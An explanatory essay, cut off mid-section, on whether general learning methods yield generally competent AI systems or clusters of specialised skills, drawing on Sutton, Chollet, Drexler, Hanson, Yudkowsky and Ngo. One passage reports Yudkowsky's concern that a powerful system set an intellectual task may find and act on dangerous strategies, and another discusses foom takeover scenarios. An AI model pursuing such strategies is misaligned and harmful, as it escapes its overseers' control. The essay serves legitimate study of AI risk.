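# General learning methods and general competence in AI systems

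## A learning method and the system it trains

Developers produce most of today's AI systems by training. They choose a procedure, run it on a large body of data, and obtain a program whose behaviour nobody wrote out by hand. The procedure is the learning method, and the program is the trained system. A learning method is general if it works on many kinds of problem, even if it produces a different system for each one, whereas a trained system is general if that one system performs well on many kinds of task. AI research has had great success with general methods, but researchers disagree about what this implies for the systems. Some think that a system with enough training acquires a single reusable ability to steer toward outcomes, while others think it acquires many separate skills in the same network.

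### How a trained system comes about

Nearly all the systems at issue are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start out random, so the untrained network's output is useless. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI capabilities and risks for policymakers, describes training as repeated correction, in which an algorithm responds to the network's mistakes by adjusting the weights to improve performance.

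The standard algorithm for these corrections is gradient descent. The developer picks an objective, usually a loss L, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data when its weights are w. The gradient ∇L(w) is the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, so the algorithm takes a small step the other way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here η sets the step size. The algorithm repeats the step many times, usually on a fresh sample of the data. Nothing in the formula is specific to chess, French or photographs. The algorithm requires data and a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, so the same few lines of code work for almost any task.

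Developers use reinforcement learning when they can score a result but nobody can supply the right answer. The system acts, the developers' scoring rule returns a reward or a penalty, and the algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For neural networks, the algorithm usually does this by gradient descent again, on an objective built from the rewards.

Language-model pretraining applies gradient descent to text. The network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a very large corpus. People write about nearly everything, so lowering the loss requires some grasp of grammar, arithmetic, chemistry and the conventions of legal prose. Developers then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on a smaller, more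 specific set of examples, and often use reinforcement learning as well.

The training method, data, objective and network size together determine what a trained system can do. Gradient descent on labelled photographs of cats and dogs produces a network that can only tell the two apart, while the same method applied to a large part of the web produces one that can translate, summarise and write code.

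When training stops, the weights stay fixed, and they determine the system's competence, meaning what it can do without further change to its weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, when a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. This extra computation improves performance without changing the weights. Developers also continue fine-tuning after release, which changes the weights and so, strictly speaking, makes a new trained system.

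### General learning without general competence

General learning is thus a property of a method, and general competence a property of a single trained system. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, give a formula for the latter. Let f(t) be a system's score on task t, between 0 and 1, and let Q(t) be the share of task t in the range of tasks under consideration. For a finite list of tasks, the system's generality is its expected score:

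generality = Σ Q(t) · f(t)

General competence is therefore always relative to a choice of tasks, and a system can look general on one list and narrow on another. A system that fails only on trivial tasks can also have the same average as one that fails only on the hardest, so Dhar and colleagues add a measure of how success falls off as difficulty rises. Neither the average nor this measure depends on the mechanism inside the system.

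The cat-and-dog network shows that general learning does not require general competence. Its training method would have worked on X-rays or handwriting, but the network is useless for both. The distinction is easy to miss because, as Drexler (2019) pointed out in *Reframing Superintelligence*, people use the word "intelligent" for both learning and competence. They call a child intelligent for learning quickly, though the child is not yet much good at anything, and they call an expert intelligent for what the expert can do. This ambiguity rarely matters with humans, because their learning and competence are so closely linked. But an expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems, and people would still call that expert intelligent.

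AI developers routinely separate a learning method from the system it trains, since each released version of a system can be a fixed piece of software. In reinforcement learning, for example, rewards shape an agent's behaviour during training, and the trained agent then performs without receiving any. Drexler compared humans and AI systems on this and related points. People cannot help learning as they act, whereas an AI system can act without learning and learn without acting. A learning method can pool the experience of many copies running in parallel, while a person has a single, sequential stream of experience. People pass on what they know through instruction and study, but developers can copy a file. Drexler criticised the usual definitions of superintelligence, from I. J. Good's in 1966 to Nick Bostrom's in 2014, for describing a machine with superhuman adult competence without specifying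 how learning enters into it.

Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that preceded the report of the same name, contrasted "general learning" with "universal competence" and doubted that anyone could train for universal competence as a single task. He asked what reward would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots. Language-model pretraining has since supplied something like an answer for whatever exists as text, because one loss covers both the chemistry and the Greek. His doubt still has force, however, on the separate question of whether one loss produces one ability.

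### Skill and the acquisition of skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes much the same distinction and reserves the word "intelligence" for learning. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill over some range of tasks, with allowance for how hard the tasks are to generalise to. In his formal model, an "intelligent system" generates a "skill program", a frozen version of its capabilities at one task, and only the skill program is tested. This reverses common usage, because the algorithm that trains game-playing networks is the intelligent system, and the network that comes out of a training run on one game is a skill program.

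Chollet discounts skill because developers can produce it with enough data and engineering. For example, a lookup table could store situations from a video game with a good action for each, and respond to any new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, the table would play the game well, and an engineer could build a table for every other game too. All these tables together would generalise no better than the first. We can't tell from scores alone whether a system that performs well on many tasks is just a very large collection of such tables.

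We can safely infer general ability from a person's skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used broader abilities to learn it. But a machine may have acquired its skill another way. Chollet cites OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2 that trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found strategies that reliably beat it.

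Chollet also judged the deep learning of 2019 to be conceptually close to a lookup table. That judgment predates GPT-3, so it can't be assumed to apply to later systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC, the set of abstract puzzles he designed to measure intelligence by his definition, may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The distinction between having a skill and being good at acquiring skills does not depend on either point, because both concern how well particular systems or tests meet Chollet's standard.

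### What "The Bitter Lesson" claims

Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known case for general methods. Sutton claims that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computation have outperformed methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. He argues that the available computation is roughly constant over a single project, so encoding expert knowledge brings a quick gain. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, the hand-built approach levels off, and search and learning overtake it.

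He supports this with four histories:

- In chess, deep search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had worked on the special structure of the game.
- Go followed some twenty years later, with search and learning from self-play.
- In speech recognition, statistical models won a competition in the 1970s against systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.
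- In computer vision, neural networks that retain only convolution (the same small filter applied across the whole image) and a few built-in invariances displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

Researchers, he concludes, should build in only "meta-methods" that can find the world's complexity for themselves.

Sutton's essay makes a claim about methods. Each of its four histories ends with programs for a single field. The 1997 chess program hardly learned at all, but it is included because Sutton counts search as a general method alongside learning. Someone could accept the whole essay and still expect general methods to keep producing narrow systems indefinitely. Sutton ends by saying he wants agents that can discover things as people do. Such agents would have a high level of general competence, but his four histories are not evidence that general methods produce them.

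The two kinds of generality give four combinations. "Method" in this table takes in building by hand as well as learning.

| | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow method** | Speech recognisers of the 1970s with hand-built knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract | Empty: no known example |
| **General method** | AlphaZero at Go; OpenAI Five at Dota 2 | GPT-3 and later language models |

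The empty cell was once the field's main hope. Chollet recounts that early AI researchers widely believed they would solve intelligence by encoding human skills as formal rules and human knowledge as databases. Nobody has managed this, though that does not prove it impossible. The bottom row matters more here because general learning methods appear on both sides of it, so the generality of the method cannot explain why one system is narrow and another broad. The obvious candidate is the breadth of the data and the objective.

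### When the trained system is itself a learner

Language models also blur the line between method and system, because a trained model can pick up a task from instructions or examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Until then, researchers had usually fine-tuned a model separately for each task, on thousands of examples or more. Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, and tested it with every weight frozen. They specified each task in the input text with an instruction alone, an instruction and one worked example, or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Extra examples often helped larger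 models more, although GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of inference and reading comprehension.

By the definitions above, in-context learning belongs to competence because the weights do not change, but it is a competence at learning. This is consistent with Drexler's statement that the ability to learn is itself a capability. It fits less easily into Chollet's scheme. GPT-3 resembles a skill program because its weights are frozen, yet it does some of what an intelligent system does whenever someone gives it a new kind of example.

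Researchers disagree about how much learning takes place in in-context learning. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises a pattern from training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans toward recognition and treats in-context learning as an efficient way to activate knowledge from pretraining. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, lean toward learning. They show that attention, the operation by which a language model relates parts of its input to one another, has a mathematical form that mirrors gradient descent, and they interpret the examples in a prompt as producing a temporary, implicit update to the model. In their experiments, in-context learning behaved much like explicit fine-tuning. The likeness has limits, though. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) describes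 an attempt to train models so that a weight update would have the same effect as putting the information in the prompt, which only partly closed the gap.

If in-context learning is mostly recognition, it is an effective way to retrieve skills the model already has. If models instead learn new tasks from scratch, then training has produced a system that is itself a fairly general learner. Learning this way would still not amount to an ability to pursue outcomes, since a model can continue a pattern of translated words without choosing actions toward a goal.

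### One steering core or many skills

Steering means choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome, such as winning a chess game, getting a faulty program to pass its tests, or negotiating a lower price. One hypothesis is that broad training produces a general steering core, a single mechanism that the system reuses across domains to choose actions toward outcomes. Only the details would be specific to chess, code or bargaining. The rival hypothesis is that the system has specialised competences, many separately learned skills that each apply to a range of tasks and share little machinery for steering. A system of either kind could score well on the same broad set of tests.

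Dhar and colleagues make a similar separation in their formal work. They distinguish generality, which is only average performance across tasks, from what they call realism, the assumption that one underlying property of the system explains its scores on all tasks. They argue that generality doesn't require this assumption, which is true by definition. Their illustration is weaker as evidence. An engineer who posits a single "athletic intelligence" fails to build a robot that can play handball, badminton and polo, but they simply stipulate that the three sports make incompatible demands. A steering core is also more specific than realism, because the property that explains the scores might be something with no bearing on the choice of actions, such as a large vocabulary or a good memory.

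The same caution applies to two measurements that researchers often use to study the question, transfer and the general factor. Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. A shared core should produce transfer, but so would shared facts. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. It too can have causes other than a common mechanism for steering.

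Mixtures are also possible. A network might reuse one planning mechanism across mathematics and programming but rely on unrelated habits in conversation. Or it might have a common core that can do little without specialised knowledge of each domain. Some of the steering may lie outside the weights, because developers often wrap a model in scaffolding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scaffolding as additional software that lets a model plan ahead and pursue goals.

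## The argument for a shared steering ability and the case against it

Researchers who expect a general steering core usually start from the success of general methods. They rarely set the argument out in steps, but it comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. One simple learning method masters many domains.
2. Those domains share structure.
3. Strong training finds the shared structure, because it is cheaper or works better than a separate trick for each domain.
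4. The shared structure is skill at steering.
5. So sufficiently capable systems will have a general steering core.

Premise 1 is about a learning method, and the conclusion is about trained systems. Premise 3 links them with a claim about what training leaves in the weights. That claim needs separate evidence, no matter how many domains the method succeeds in.

Premise 1 is well supported, but it supports premise 2 less than it appears to. Photographs and Go both meet gradient descent's few requirements, but a good solution to one may not resemble a good solution to the other. The learning algorithm may already exploit everything the two have in common, and that algorithm is not part of the trained model.

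The same confusion can arise in the theory of ideal agents. AIXI is a formal model of a perfectly general agent, which theorists treat as the upper limit of intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI is a learning algorithm. To be fair, it should therefore be compared with a language model's architecture and training algorithm, scored over a whole lifetime of learning, not with a trained language model.

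A little arithmetic shows what premise 3 requires. Suppose a network must handle k domains, and a separate trick for each domain uses up s units of its capacity. A shared mechanism uses c units once, plus a units per domain to adapt it. If a is smaller than s, sharing is cheaper when

c + k·a < k·s, or equivalently k > c / (s − a)

With c = 100, a = 2 and s = 12, sharing saves capacity only from the eleventh domain onward. Gradient descent does not make this calculation, so the inequality is only a rough guide to when training favors sharing. It still shows that k must be the number of domains that one network learns. If developers train a new network for every game, k is 1 each time, and even after a hundred successes, none of those networks would save capacity by sharing anything across games.

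Premise 4 can fail even if the other three hold. Chess commentary, legal advice and programming share a language, some arithmetic and many facts. A network could reuse all of that across domains and still choose its actions by separate habits in each.

### Routes and maps

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defend the idea of general intelligence in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles deep, but neither can do what the other does. Humans have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in machines they designed, although their ancestors never faced an engineering problem much harder than making a spear. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humans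 must have a very general ability to learn and solve problems. They don't claim that this ability is universal, since unaided humans cannot match the best chess programs.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, could steer a chessboard toward a win but could not play checkers or Go, or drive to a shop for milk. The algorithms behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could also play excellent chess, and a variant of them broke the previous records in chess and excelled at Atari video games. Although these algorithms still couldn't fetch milk, Yudkowsky and Soares call them more general than Deep Blue.

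Their wording is accurate, since they write about "algorithms" and "methods". But the AlphaGo example therefore supports only premise 1. The same training method produced separate chess and Go players, each with its own weights. The comparison with Deep Blue is also uneven, because it compares a finished machine with a training method. Deep Blue's search method also carries over to other board games, once an engineer supplies the rules and a way to score positions. And a finished Go network is as useless at chess as Deep Blue was at Go. The advance was that the newer method needed much less human work for each game.

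The supplement's other example is closer to premise 3. Two people move to a new town. Alice memorises separate routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies the map. Alice may be faster on her routes, and Beth has to spend time planning. But Beth can drive to places she has never been, avoid rush-hour traffic, and perhaps even design the streets of another town. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that some learning resembles Beth's and produces mental gears that a mind can reuse in many situations.

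Alice and Beth have both finished learning, so the example concerns competence. Whether training would produce a learner like Beth depends on the errands. If a learner is scored only on three fixed destinations, Alice gets the better score with less effort, and the map helps only when the destinations vary. Beth also knows the town's layout and can plan a route from it, while Alice has neither the knowledge nor the planning ability. The steering core would correspond to the planning ability. A network might learn an excellent map of the world and use it in every task without having one shared planner.

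Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no mature theory behind their argument. They loosely define an intelligence as more general if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, but say they cannot formalise this definition. They recommend judging generality by how much something learns instead of how much it knows. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) opposes their view, describing human intelligence as a collection of specialised capabilities shaped by selection pressures and rejecting the idea of a universal competence engine. Yet it proposes a similar measure of AI progress, the speed and efficiency with which systems acquire new skills. The two sides can agree on that measure and still disagree about the mechanism, because a system might learn quickly through one deep faculty or by recombining a large stock of parts.

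### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky had argued about much the same question with the economist Robin Hanson in 2017. The two had earlier debated "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. After that debate, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which reached a superhuman level at Go after three days of play against itself, without learning from human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side.

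Yudkowsky recalled that in the earlier debate, Hanson doubted that "architecture", the basic design of a mind, mattered much. Hanson put more weight on accumulated knowledge of particular domains and on special-purpose components, which he expected many companies to build and trade. When Yudkowsky pointed to humans' large advantage over chimpanzees, Hanson attributed it to a one-time gain, the ability to accumulate culture.

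Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence against this in several ways. Its developers discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and the program played better without it. It came from a single laboratory and had a simpler design than its predecessors, so there was no sign of a market in components. In two years, computer Go also went from programs that could not come close to beating a professional to programs far better than any human player, without any program having to improve itself.

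Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that Go is a closed world in which a program can generate its own practice, and answered that humans still needed centuries to learn it. Hanson could argue that the real world contains facts that even very fast AI systems would be slow to learn, and Yudkowsky proposed writing that assumption down and watching for evidence against it. He conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI" and that he would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress. But he argued that if capabilities grew this fast even without whatever makes humans general, Hanson's expectation of slow, domain-by-domain progress looked wrong.

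Hanson replied that the issue was how fast one system's abilities could grow relative to everyone else's, across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science has long produced simple, general tools that are superhuman at particular jobs. Computers sort lists better than any person, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions with little more than matrix inversion. Hanson welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but saw no reason to think it was the last one anyone would need, or even close to it.

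Hanson agreed that design matters a great deal for a single simple tool. In his experience of software, however, most problems need complicated combinations of tools, and the hard part is managing the complexity. The best evidence on whether broad systems must be complex would therefore come from broad systems. The human brain is arguably one, and future AI systems might be others. One capable program that relied mainly on one simple tool would be weak evidence either way. He added that neither view was easy to disprove.

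Hanson had the stronger argument about what AlphaGo Zero showed. Success in another domain is evidence for premise 1, but a system that plays only Go cannot show how a system that does everything would work. However, his test also meant that evidence from broader systems could count against him, and GPT-3 is the kind of broad system he had said would be informative. It has a fairly simple architecture, and OpenAI did not assemble it from separate components for translation, arithmetic and trivia. Yudkowsky remarked in 2021 that Hanson had not expected anything like GPT-3 to exist.

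Even so, a model with a simple architecture and short training code can be very complicated once trained. Gradient descent could have filled GPT-3's weights with the large amount of domain-specific detail that Hanson expected engineers to write by hand. If so, Hanson was right that broad competence requires this complexity, though he was wrong about where it would come from.

Yudkowsky did not think every skill was tied to a general core. In an earlier encyclopedia entry on general intelligence, he asked how far a natural design for a system that can do one thing is from a design that can do another. Driving red cars is close to driving blue cars, while playing tic-tac-toe is far from recognising pictures of cats. He rejected the extreme view that even tic-tac-toe requires a deep general algorithm, and accepted that superhuman Go had turned out not to need a general AI, contrary to some serious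 predictions. On this account, premise 2 is a matter of degree, and someone has to establish the distance for each pair of domains.

### Deep and shallow problem-solving

The fullest discussion of those distances is a written conversation from September 2021 between Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Yudkowsky, with Soares as moderator. Ngo suggested that developers might build systems that understand the world much better than people do but are much less agentic, meaning less inclined and less equipped to pursue goals. He thought a system trained mainly to predict would by default lack much of the machinery that people use to act on their goals.

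Yudkowsky replied that many problems that look different have a common form. Each has a space of possible inputs x, a function R that gives the result of each input, and a function S that scores the results. Solving the problem means finding an x for which S(R(x)) is high. A chess move, a step in a proof and a plan for persuading someone can each be x. This is the best support for premise 4 because it describes the proposed shared structure. But a common form does not guarantee a common mechanism. Nearly any task fits the formula if the score is whether the answer is right, and a table of memorised answers can produce a high-scoring x as well as a planner can.

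Yudkowsky used driving as a metaphor for how close some tasks are. He said nobody can train a system to drive red cars very well without also giving it the capacity to drive blue ones, because gradient descent finds nearly the same patterns for both. He later clarified that the system need never have driven a blue car, but would be able to if its reasoning ever led it to try. The metaphor works because a car's color obviously has nothing to do with driving it. The two of them disagreed about whether proving theorems and manipulating people are related in the same way.

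He also argued from the human brain. People have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars, so they must do it with abilities that also serve other purposes. This counts against a brain with one module for each job, but that is the least plausible kind of specialisation. A carpenter builds a wardrobe without a wardrobe-building tool, by using many tools that each do a narrow piece of work. The brain could likewise design cars by combining specialised parts in new ways, so the lack of a Car Design Cortex fits that account as well as it fits a single steering core.

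Ngo described an AI that learns to prove theorems in a contest between a problem-setter and a solver. He expected that it could become far better than any human at this without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky said that Ngo was probably underestimating the connection, since someone who doesn't know how people prove theorems will imagine that the abilities involved are more separate than they are. Ngo answered that people who don't know the mechanisms behind human abilities also tend to make the opposite mistake and lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would assume that any mind that could see could also hear. Ignorance alone therefore gives little support to either position, because the direction of the error depends on the mechanisms.

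Yudkowsky made a larger concession about mathematics. He thought it possible, though not certain, that a "shallow mind" could prove a famous open conjecture. It would memorise a vast number of fairly shallow proof patterns through self-play and make up for its lack of depth with a wide memory and a deep search. He also said that a mathematician built along the lines of GPT-3 would need an outer framework, like AlphaZero's, to direct the search. Ordinary program code around the network would then do part of the steering, while the network supplied the patterns. The word "sufficiently" in the argument's conclusion is therefore important, because in some domains a system might go far past human level before it needed a steering core of its own.

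Yudkowsky thought science was harder because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and devise experiments. Devising an experiment is a form of planning, since it means searching for a set-up whose result would tell two hypotheses apart. Ngo thought a system could have a little of this ability or a lot, depending on its training data. Yudkowsky doubted that the amount mattered. He compared it to a sixteenth-century society trying to make mRNA vaccines, which would need nearly all the same facilities to make one as to make a million.

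Ngo and Yudkowsky both considered GPT-3 a poor example of a steering core. Ngo noted that it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky called it an interaction among "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns", and suspected that adding more layers to such a network would not produce true general intelligence. So in 2021 Yudkowsky, the leading defender of a common core, described the broadest system of its day in the terms of the rival hypothesis. This admission is important to the argument because it means that even very broad competence need not indicate a core.

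Yudkowsky and Ngo did agree on a rough test. A system that has memorised shallow patterns should fail on an example slightly outside its training data. Yudkowsky began to describe a language model that could work out 27 × 18 but not the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18, then withdrew the example because OpenAI's programming model Codex had shown that these two abilities were close together. Ngo imagined an agent trained on experiments that last a few hours or days, which would lose track of what it was doing over a week or a month because nobody had trained it to remember for that long. Yudkowsky recalled a network called Transformer-XL that trained on stretches of about 380 tokens and could then handle about 4,000. This tenfold extension did not surprise Ngo. A hundredfold one would have surprised him a little, but would not have surprised Yudkowsky.

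Neither case is strong evidence about steering. Multiplication and finding the area of a rectangle use the same calculation, and a longer attention span may come from how the architecture represents position. The test also needs care, because specialised skills can cover many new situations. A model that has learned to treat any string of letters as a variable will handle a made-up word in an equation without having invented a new skill. If it has many such templates, at many levels of abstraction, it can handle a good deal of new material by fitting it into them.

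### Prediction without steering

Drexler's 2018 talk gives a concrete example of Ngo's suggestion that understanding can grow without agency. Drexler asked his audience to imagine a superhuman translation system. Translating a chemistry book well takes some chemistry, and translating a novel well takes knowledge of history and human motives, so the ideal translator would know everything about the world. Yet its job is to receive one string of characters and return another, and Drexler did not consider it an agent, however much it knew. He similarly proposed a model that predicts how people would react to an event, which other systems could consult before they acted.

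If such systems are possible, premise 4 is doubtful, because broad training could find structure that is mostly knowledge of the world. Language-model pretraining is largely this kind of training. One reply is that much of the text it uses was written by people pursuing goals, or describes such people. To predict the next move in a negotiation, a model may have to represent what each side wants and work out how they might get it. It would then have some of the abilities that steering requires, even without goals of its own, and a prompt or further training could put them to use.

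Yudkowsky answered in the 2021 conversation that a system's output affects the world whatever its developers call the task. A powerful system that thinks about a domain containing dangerous strategies may find them, even if its official task is only an intellectual problem. This is a serious point about safety, but it assumes a powerful problem-solver inside the system and does not show that training for prediction creates one. A model could also predict a negotiator's behavior from many remembered patterns of negotiation that have little in common with the patterns it uses to predict chess moves. The objection therefore remains possible, since prediction can improve a great deal without steering and nobody has shown by argument alone how far.

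### A general learner must learn something

Drexler's doubt about training for universal competence as a single task is also his most direct challenge to the idea that general learning methods lead to generally competent systems. He thought general learning algorithms were very plausible, including ones that are good at choosing other algorithms for a particular task. But someone still has to decide what to train the learner on, and he saw "everything in the world" as a great many separate tasks.

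In his 2019 report, Drexler turned this into a positive proposal, which he called comprehensive AI services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Substantially distinct systems would handle translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and computer security, and each would draw on narrower services. When a client needs something new, development services propose a design, then implement, criticise, test and release it, and later upgrade it with data from all the copies in use. Drexler regards general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. In his model the whole pool of services has this ability, and no single system needs it.

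The pool could gain a new skill without any system modifying itself, because the skill would come from building another system. Drexler saw the beginnings of this in 2018, when reinforcement-learning systems were designing neural networks that outperformed those designed by people. He did not object to agents as products, such as a self-driving car, which plans and acts toward a goal but has a limited task. In military settings, he expected AI systems to offer high-quality plans with different trade-offs. He expected commanders to choose among the plans because commanders would not want to give up that power.

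The services model shows that an economy can be broadly competent without a general steering core in any one system, but not that a broad system would lack a core if someone trained one. Drexler's argument that developers had no compelling reason to build general-purpose agents concerned incentives and engineering, whereas Premise 3 concerns what happens inside a network when developers do train it broadly.

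*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 reassessment of Drexler's report, faulted it for leaving out foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many jobs. The reassessment granted that Drexler published only two months before GPT-2 appeared. Its author had understood the report to describe developers training a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that are cheapest to automate. This approach becomes extremely wasteful once training is expensive.

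The reassessment illustrated this with invented prices. Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Suppose instead that a general model costs $999 billion and can then learn any task for another $1 billion. For n tasks the totals, in billions of dollars, are

- from scratch: 1,000·n
- with a shared model: 999 + n

The two totals are equal for one task, but for 100 tasks the first is $100 trillion and the second about $1.1 trillion. Because most of the cost is shared across tasks, automation could also spread through the economy much more suddenly than Drexler suggested. The reassessment still predicted some specialisation, because smaller models are cheaper to run and a translator needs a much smaller model than a system that does a chief executive's work.

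Readers disagreed about how much of Drexler's forecast had proved correct. One critic argued that GPT-4 was much more unified than anyone would have expected from the report, since its copies had the same memories and largely the same values and did not divide into modules. The reassessment's author replied that GPT-4 was highly general but still a bounded service, as Drexler had described, and did not coordinate with its copies to pursue long-term aims. Drexler was largely wrong to expect specialised products, but he also expected people to use AI systems for bounded jobs, and the GPT-4 of 2023 fitted that well enough.

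In 2020, Ngo distinguished a task-based route to high capability from a generalisation-based one. On the task-based route, developers train systems on the tasks they want done. On the generalisation-based route, they train a system on something broad and rely on it to do new tasks with little or no specific training. The services model as most readers understood it follows the task-based route, and foundation models follow the generalisation-based one. The success of foundation models is evidence for part of premise 3, because a single network would not adapt to new tasks so easily if it shared nothing across them. But shared knowledge of language and the world would also make adaptation easy. The generalisation-based route could lead to a steering core, or to a very large library of facts and skills that a little fine-tuning can put to new use.

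Reed (2026) also raises a new form of Drexler's question about what to train on. *The Goodhart Singularity*, a self-described bombastic essay, observes that the AI industry once stood out for its search for general intelligence but has converged on coding and AI research. Many people in the industry expect superintelligence in every domain soon after AI systems can do AI research. Reed doubts this. If research ability comes from a general steering core, it should carry over to other fields almost at once. If it is a specialised competence, an automated researcher might still produce good systems for other fields, but it would have to train them one after another and find data and a reward for each. That would closely resemble Drexler's service of developing new services.

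### What each hypothesis predicts

Argument alone does not settle premises 3 and 4, so choosing between the hypotheses requires evidence about trained systems. Shared knowledge can look like shared steering, so the predictions below are about tasks that have little in common except the need to choose actions toward an outcome.

| Kind of evidence | General steering core | Specialised competences |
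|---|---|---|
| **Transfer** | Training a model to plan in one domain improves its planning in distant domains, even where they share few facts or methods | Gains follow shared content, such as vocabulary, facts or calculation, and fade as the domains grow further apart |
| **Score patterns** | Scores on planning tasks from different domains rise and fall together, even among models of similar size and knowledge | Models of similar size have uneven profiles that reflect what each one trained on |
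| **Internal mechanisms** | The same parts of the network compare possible actions in chess, code and bargaining, and disabling them damages all three | Different parts do this work in each domain, and disabling one set leaves the other domains mostly intact |
| **Unfamiliar environments** | Once the model has learned the rules and the relevant facts, it plans well, and its failures come mainly from missing information | The model may state the new rules correctly and still act badly, unless the environment resembles one from training |

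## What the mathematics of learning implies

Some theorems about learning concern methods and others concern trained systems, and people often mistake a result about one for a result about the other. The usual example is the no-free-lunch theorems, which critics of general intelligence cite as proof that it cannot exist.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, published the first of these theorems in the 1990s. To see how it works, suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, each labeled yes or no. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C.

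The three inputs have 2³ = 8 possible labellings. If the learner has seen that A is yes and B is no, two labellings remain, which differ only in C's label. Whatever the learner predicts for C, it is right in one and wrong in the other. The same is true of the other three pairs of labels it might have seen, so it is right in four of the eight labellings. Random guessing doesn't help, because a learner that answers yes with probability q is right with probability q in one labelling and 1 − q in the other, which averages to one half.

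The general theorem is that if all labellings are equally likely, every learner has the same expected accuracy on inputs outside its training data, which is 50% for yes-or-no labels. Under this assumption, a large neural network does no better on those inputs, on average, than a rule that always predicts the opposite of what the data suggest.

The tie covers the full distribution of scores as well as the average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule gets all three mornings right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three histories, and none right in the remaining history.

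In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for search, in which an algorithm tries inputs one at a time to find one with a good score. Averaged over all possible scoring functions, every search algorithm does equally well. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert 2020) gives the example of a search for low values, where a procedure that moves downhill does no better on average than one that moves uphill. Search is closer to steering, which Yudkowsky described in much the same way. The theorem implies that no planner can beat blind search on every conceivable problem, so a steering core could be general only over problems that have something in common.

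### Why broad learning works anyway

These results depend on giving every labelling equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that nobody has a good reason to do this, and that it amounts to assuming learning is impossible. In the three-input case, equal weights make the label of C equally likely to take either value, whatever the labels of A and B are.

Now suppose simple labellings are more common. Let the two labellings that give all three inputs the same label have probability 1/4 each, and the other six 1/12 each. If A and B are both labelled yes, the third input is also labelled yes with probability 3/4. A learner that predicts the shared label when A and B match, and guesses at random when they differ, is right 2/3 of the time, compared with 1/3 for one that predicts the other label when they match and also guesses when they differ.

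Wolpert would accept the sum but warn against concluding too much from it. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it faces, and knowing only that some problems are more common than others isn't enough to choose an algorithm. If the third label usually differed from the first two, the same learner would do badly. An explanation of why neural networks learn so many things has to show both that real problems share a certain kind of structure and that neural networks favour it.

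Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the structure in data by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Nearly all possible data have no short program. The chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by ten bits or more is at most about one in 500. Real data are often much easier to compress. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections, and of most of the tables they tried, far more than anyone could compress random labels.

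They then looked for a bias toward simplicity in the networks:

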